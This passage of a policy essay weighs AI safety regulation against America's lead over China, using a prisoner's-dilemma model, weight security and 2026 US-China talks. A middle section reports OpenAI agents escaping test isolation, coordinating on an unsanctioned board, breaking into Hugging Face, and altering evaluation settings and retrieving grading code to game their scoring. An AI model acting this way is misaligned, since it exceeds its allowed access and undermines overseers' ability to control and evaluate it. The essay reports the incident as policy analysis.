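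How long one model stays ahead is different from how long a country stays ahead. Suppose Chinese developers match every American model after seven months, but American developers keep releasing better ones. Each model then leads for only seven months, but America is always seven months ahead. This is roughly what has happened since 2023.

Fast diffusion is also a problem for Abiri's case. He wants rules to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, such as help with making biological weapons. If Chinese developers reach the same ability within months and publish the model for anyone to download, an American rule contains the danger only until then. Abiri accepts that countries acting alone will not manage these risks. A delay of a few months can still help defenders fix software or prepare for an attack, and a domestic rule can still prevent accidents at domestic companies. But supporters of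 regulation can't dismiss the American lead on the grounds that abilities spread quickly and also promise that domestic rules will contain them.

Abiri is probably right that disclosure rules do little to slow AI developers, since complying with them is estimated to take only days. But some of his evidence is poor. He cites a survey about digital assets, a term that usually refers to cryptocurrencies, as "early data from AI-specific regulation". He also reports that financial companies that completed a British testing scheme attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but those companies may have been better to begin with.

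His example of drug approval helps the other side. Reforms cut the median American review of a new drug from 26.6 months to 9.9, but a 9.9-month review of each new AI model would still be longer than the measured lead over China.

Abiri discusses false information as a near-term security danger, and recommends labels that record where an image came from, disclosure of how social media platforms rank posts, and liability for platforms. These rules may be sensible, but they would hardly slow a frontier developer, so they don't help decide whether safety is worth a smaller lead. Biological weapons are a better test, because a model could supply knowledge that someone trying to build one lacks, and a developer can check for that before release. The possibility that people lose control of a very capable system is also a better test, and Abiri thinks nobody could recall such a system.

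His argument is weakest on the idea that a small lead might compound. He answers that early controls on nuclear, chemical and biological technology gave lasting advantages to the countries that complied. But an AI model might help design its successor, which a chemical weapon doesn't do. He also writes that the weights of Llama 3, the numbers that make up the trained model, leaked within days, but he cites a March 2023 article about an earlier Meta model. Llama 3 didn't exist until a year later. The earlier model did leak, so the example still supports his point that a developer can lose control of its model.

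Abiri's strongest point is that a country can win the AI race and be less secure as a result. Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*, a newsletter essay from the spring of 2023, had made this point more vividly. It described invasion and economic strangulation by China as unlikely, and argued that a more plausible way for America to lose was for AI to throw its society into chaos while China, which controlled the technology more tightly, stayed stable. This was speculation, mostly about bots and unemployment, but any assessment of the harm from a shorter lead should also include the damage AI could do at home.

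### Why both sides might cut safety

Two rivals can each make a sensible choice and both end up worse off. Suppose America and China compete for an advantage worth 10 points. If they take equal care, each can expect 5. If only one cuts its safety tests, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Each country that cuts its tests also adds a one-in-ten chance of an accident in which both countries would lose 30 points each, which lowers each country's expected score by 3.

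| | China keeps its tests | China cuts its tests |
|---|---|---|
| America keeps its tests | 5 each | America −2, China 6 |
| America cuts its tests | America 6, China −2 | −1 each |

If China keeps its tests, America gets 6 by cutting its own and 5 by keeping them. If China cuts its tests, America gets −1 by cutting and −2 by keeping. Whatever China does, America does better by cutting, and the same is true of China. The result is what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries cut their tests and get −1 when both could have kept them and got 5.

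The result depends on the numbers chosen. Cutting tests always gains a country 4 points of advantage, so the country benefits only if the extra risk loses it fewer than 4 points on average. If the accident took away 50 points instead of 30, the average loss from each cut would be 5, and each country should keep its tests even if the other did not. Someone who thinks the possible harm is that large has a reason to support rules at home without waiting for China.

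A bigger prize has the opposite effect. If the advantage were worth 100 points, cutting would gain 40, and a country might accept a terrible risk for that gain. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang feared that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. They compared this reasoning to the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote.

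The model applies much better to a long licensing delay than to a duty to publish a safety policy. If dropping a rule saves only a few days, it might gain a country a tenth of a point, which is little reason to drop it. The model also assumes that each country chooses once, without seeing what the other does. Real governments choose repeatedly and can restore a safeguard when the other side does. But they need to see what the other side is doing, and safety tests inside a company's data centre are harder to monitor than missiles.

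### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Brookings commentary doubted that AI would soon be capable of "large-scale autonomous (and nefarious) action". Less than two years later, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

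Five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to a company statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted. Rendall and colleagues cite the break-in and an incident report from Britain's AI Security Institute as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

The damage seems to have fallen far short of the catastrophes that California's SB 53 is meant to prevent. The episode is therefore better evidence that a leading developer can lose control of its agents than of how bad the consequences would be. It is also a problem for some supporters of regulation, because SB 53 was already in force and did not prevent the break-in. A licence required before release would not have prevented it either, because the agents were still in testing.

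Rules about isolating and monitoring agents during training and testing would have had a better chance. They would also delay developers less than a licence would, since most of the expense is in staff and computing power. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August while it improved its safeguards, a longer delay than the estimated effect of a 2 per cent rise in costs. A safeguard that prevents a failure like this one may therefore save a developer more time than it takes.

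### Rules that might protect the lead

A duty to secure model weights can lengthen a lead as well as shorten it. Suppose that America is six months ahead of China, that the duty delays American developers by six days, and that the theft of a model would wipe out the whole lead. The duty then makes up for the delay if it lowers the chance of such a theft by about three percentage points.

That calculation favours the duty, because a thief who steals one model doesn't get the staff, the chips or the next model. If a theft would erase only half the lead, the duty would have to cut the risk by nearly seven points. Companies also guard their models without being told to, so the duty's benefit is only the protection it adds. But a company has less to lose from a theft than the country does, which is a reason to expect it to spend too little on security. Abiri notes that a 2023 breach at OpenAI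 exposed details of its AI development. In 2026 OpenAI's own agents reached its research computers, which also shows that a leading laboratory's defences can fail.

When one company's agents find a way out of a test, an incident report lets other developers check whether theirs could do the same. The report may have to stay confidential at first, because publishing it too early could show attackers where to look. Reporting takes little time away from research.

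Reports of dangerous incidents would matter more if America and China began to warn each other about them. The American government can warn China only about incidents it knows of, and if the law doesn't require companies to report them, the government may depend on a company to volunteer the information.

### Talks with China

An agreement to keep safeguards would solve the prisoner's dilemma if both countries could trust each other to comply. Governments had promised very little before 2026. According to Abiri, the only binding commitment in the Bletchley Declaration, issued at a 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, was to meet again.

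Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met in New York on 20 September 2026. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two governments discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Trump and Xi then met in Washington. In statements on 26 September, they promised a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI in November, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

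On 10 November Bessent described a more ambitious agenda, in which he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Unless the two sides agree on what counts as a serious incident, each can decide that an embarrassing incident of its own is not serious.

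When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for safety coordination. The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and later of a "major military operation", which would leave out smaller ones. He did not describe any way for either country to check that the other was complying. The promise was probably easier to agree on because it limits only how armed forces use AI, so both countries can keep developing more capable models as fast as before.

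Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the meeting left the dispute over chips unsettled. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Washington is thus trying to slow China's developers while asking Beijing to cooperate on safety. The two aims are compatible because rivals can share an interest in avoiding accidents, but pursuing both may make Beijing more suspicious of proposals to limit development.

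A limit that bound both countries would answer the complaint that American rules leave Chinese developers free, but only if each side could verify that the other was complying. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a ban on superintelligence would last even then, because better algorithms may eventually let people build it on widely available hardware. They are more hopeful about sharing safety research. During the Cold War, America gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want its enemy to lose control of its weapons. Neither America nor China would gain if the other lost control of a superintelligent system.

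Sharing a safety technique requires less trust than a treaty, because the receiving country can test whether the technique works. Sharing might still help a rival's developers if the technique also makes their models more useful. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff issues still unresolved. Neither leader has proposed a binding limit on AI development.
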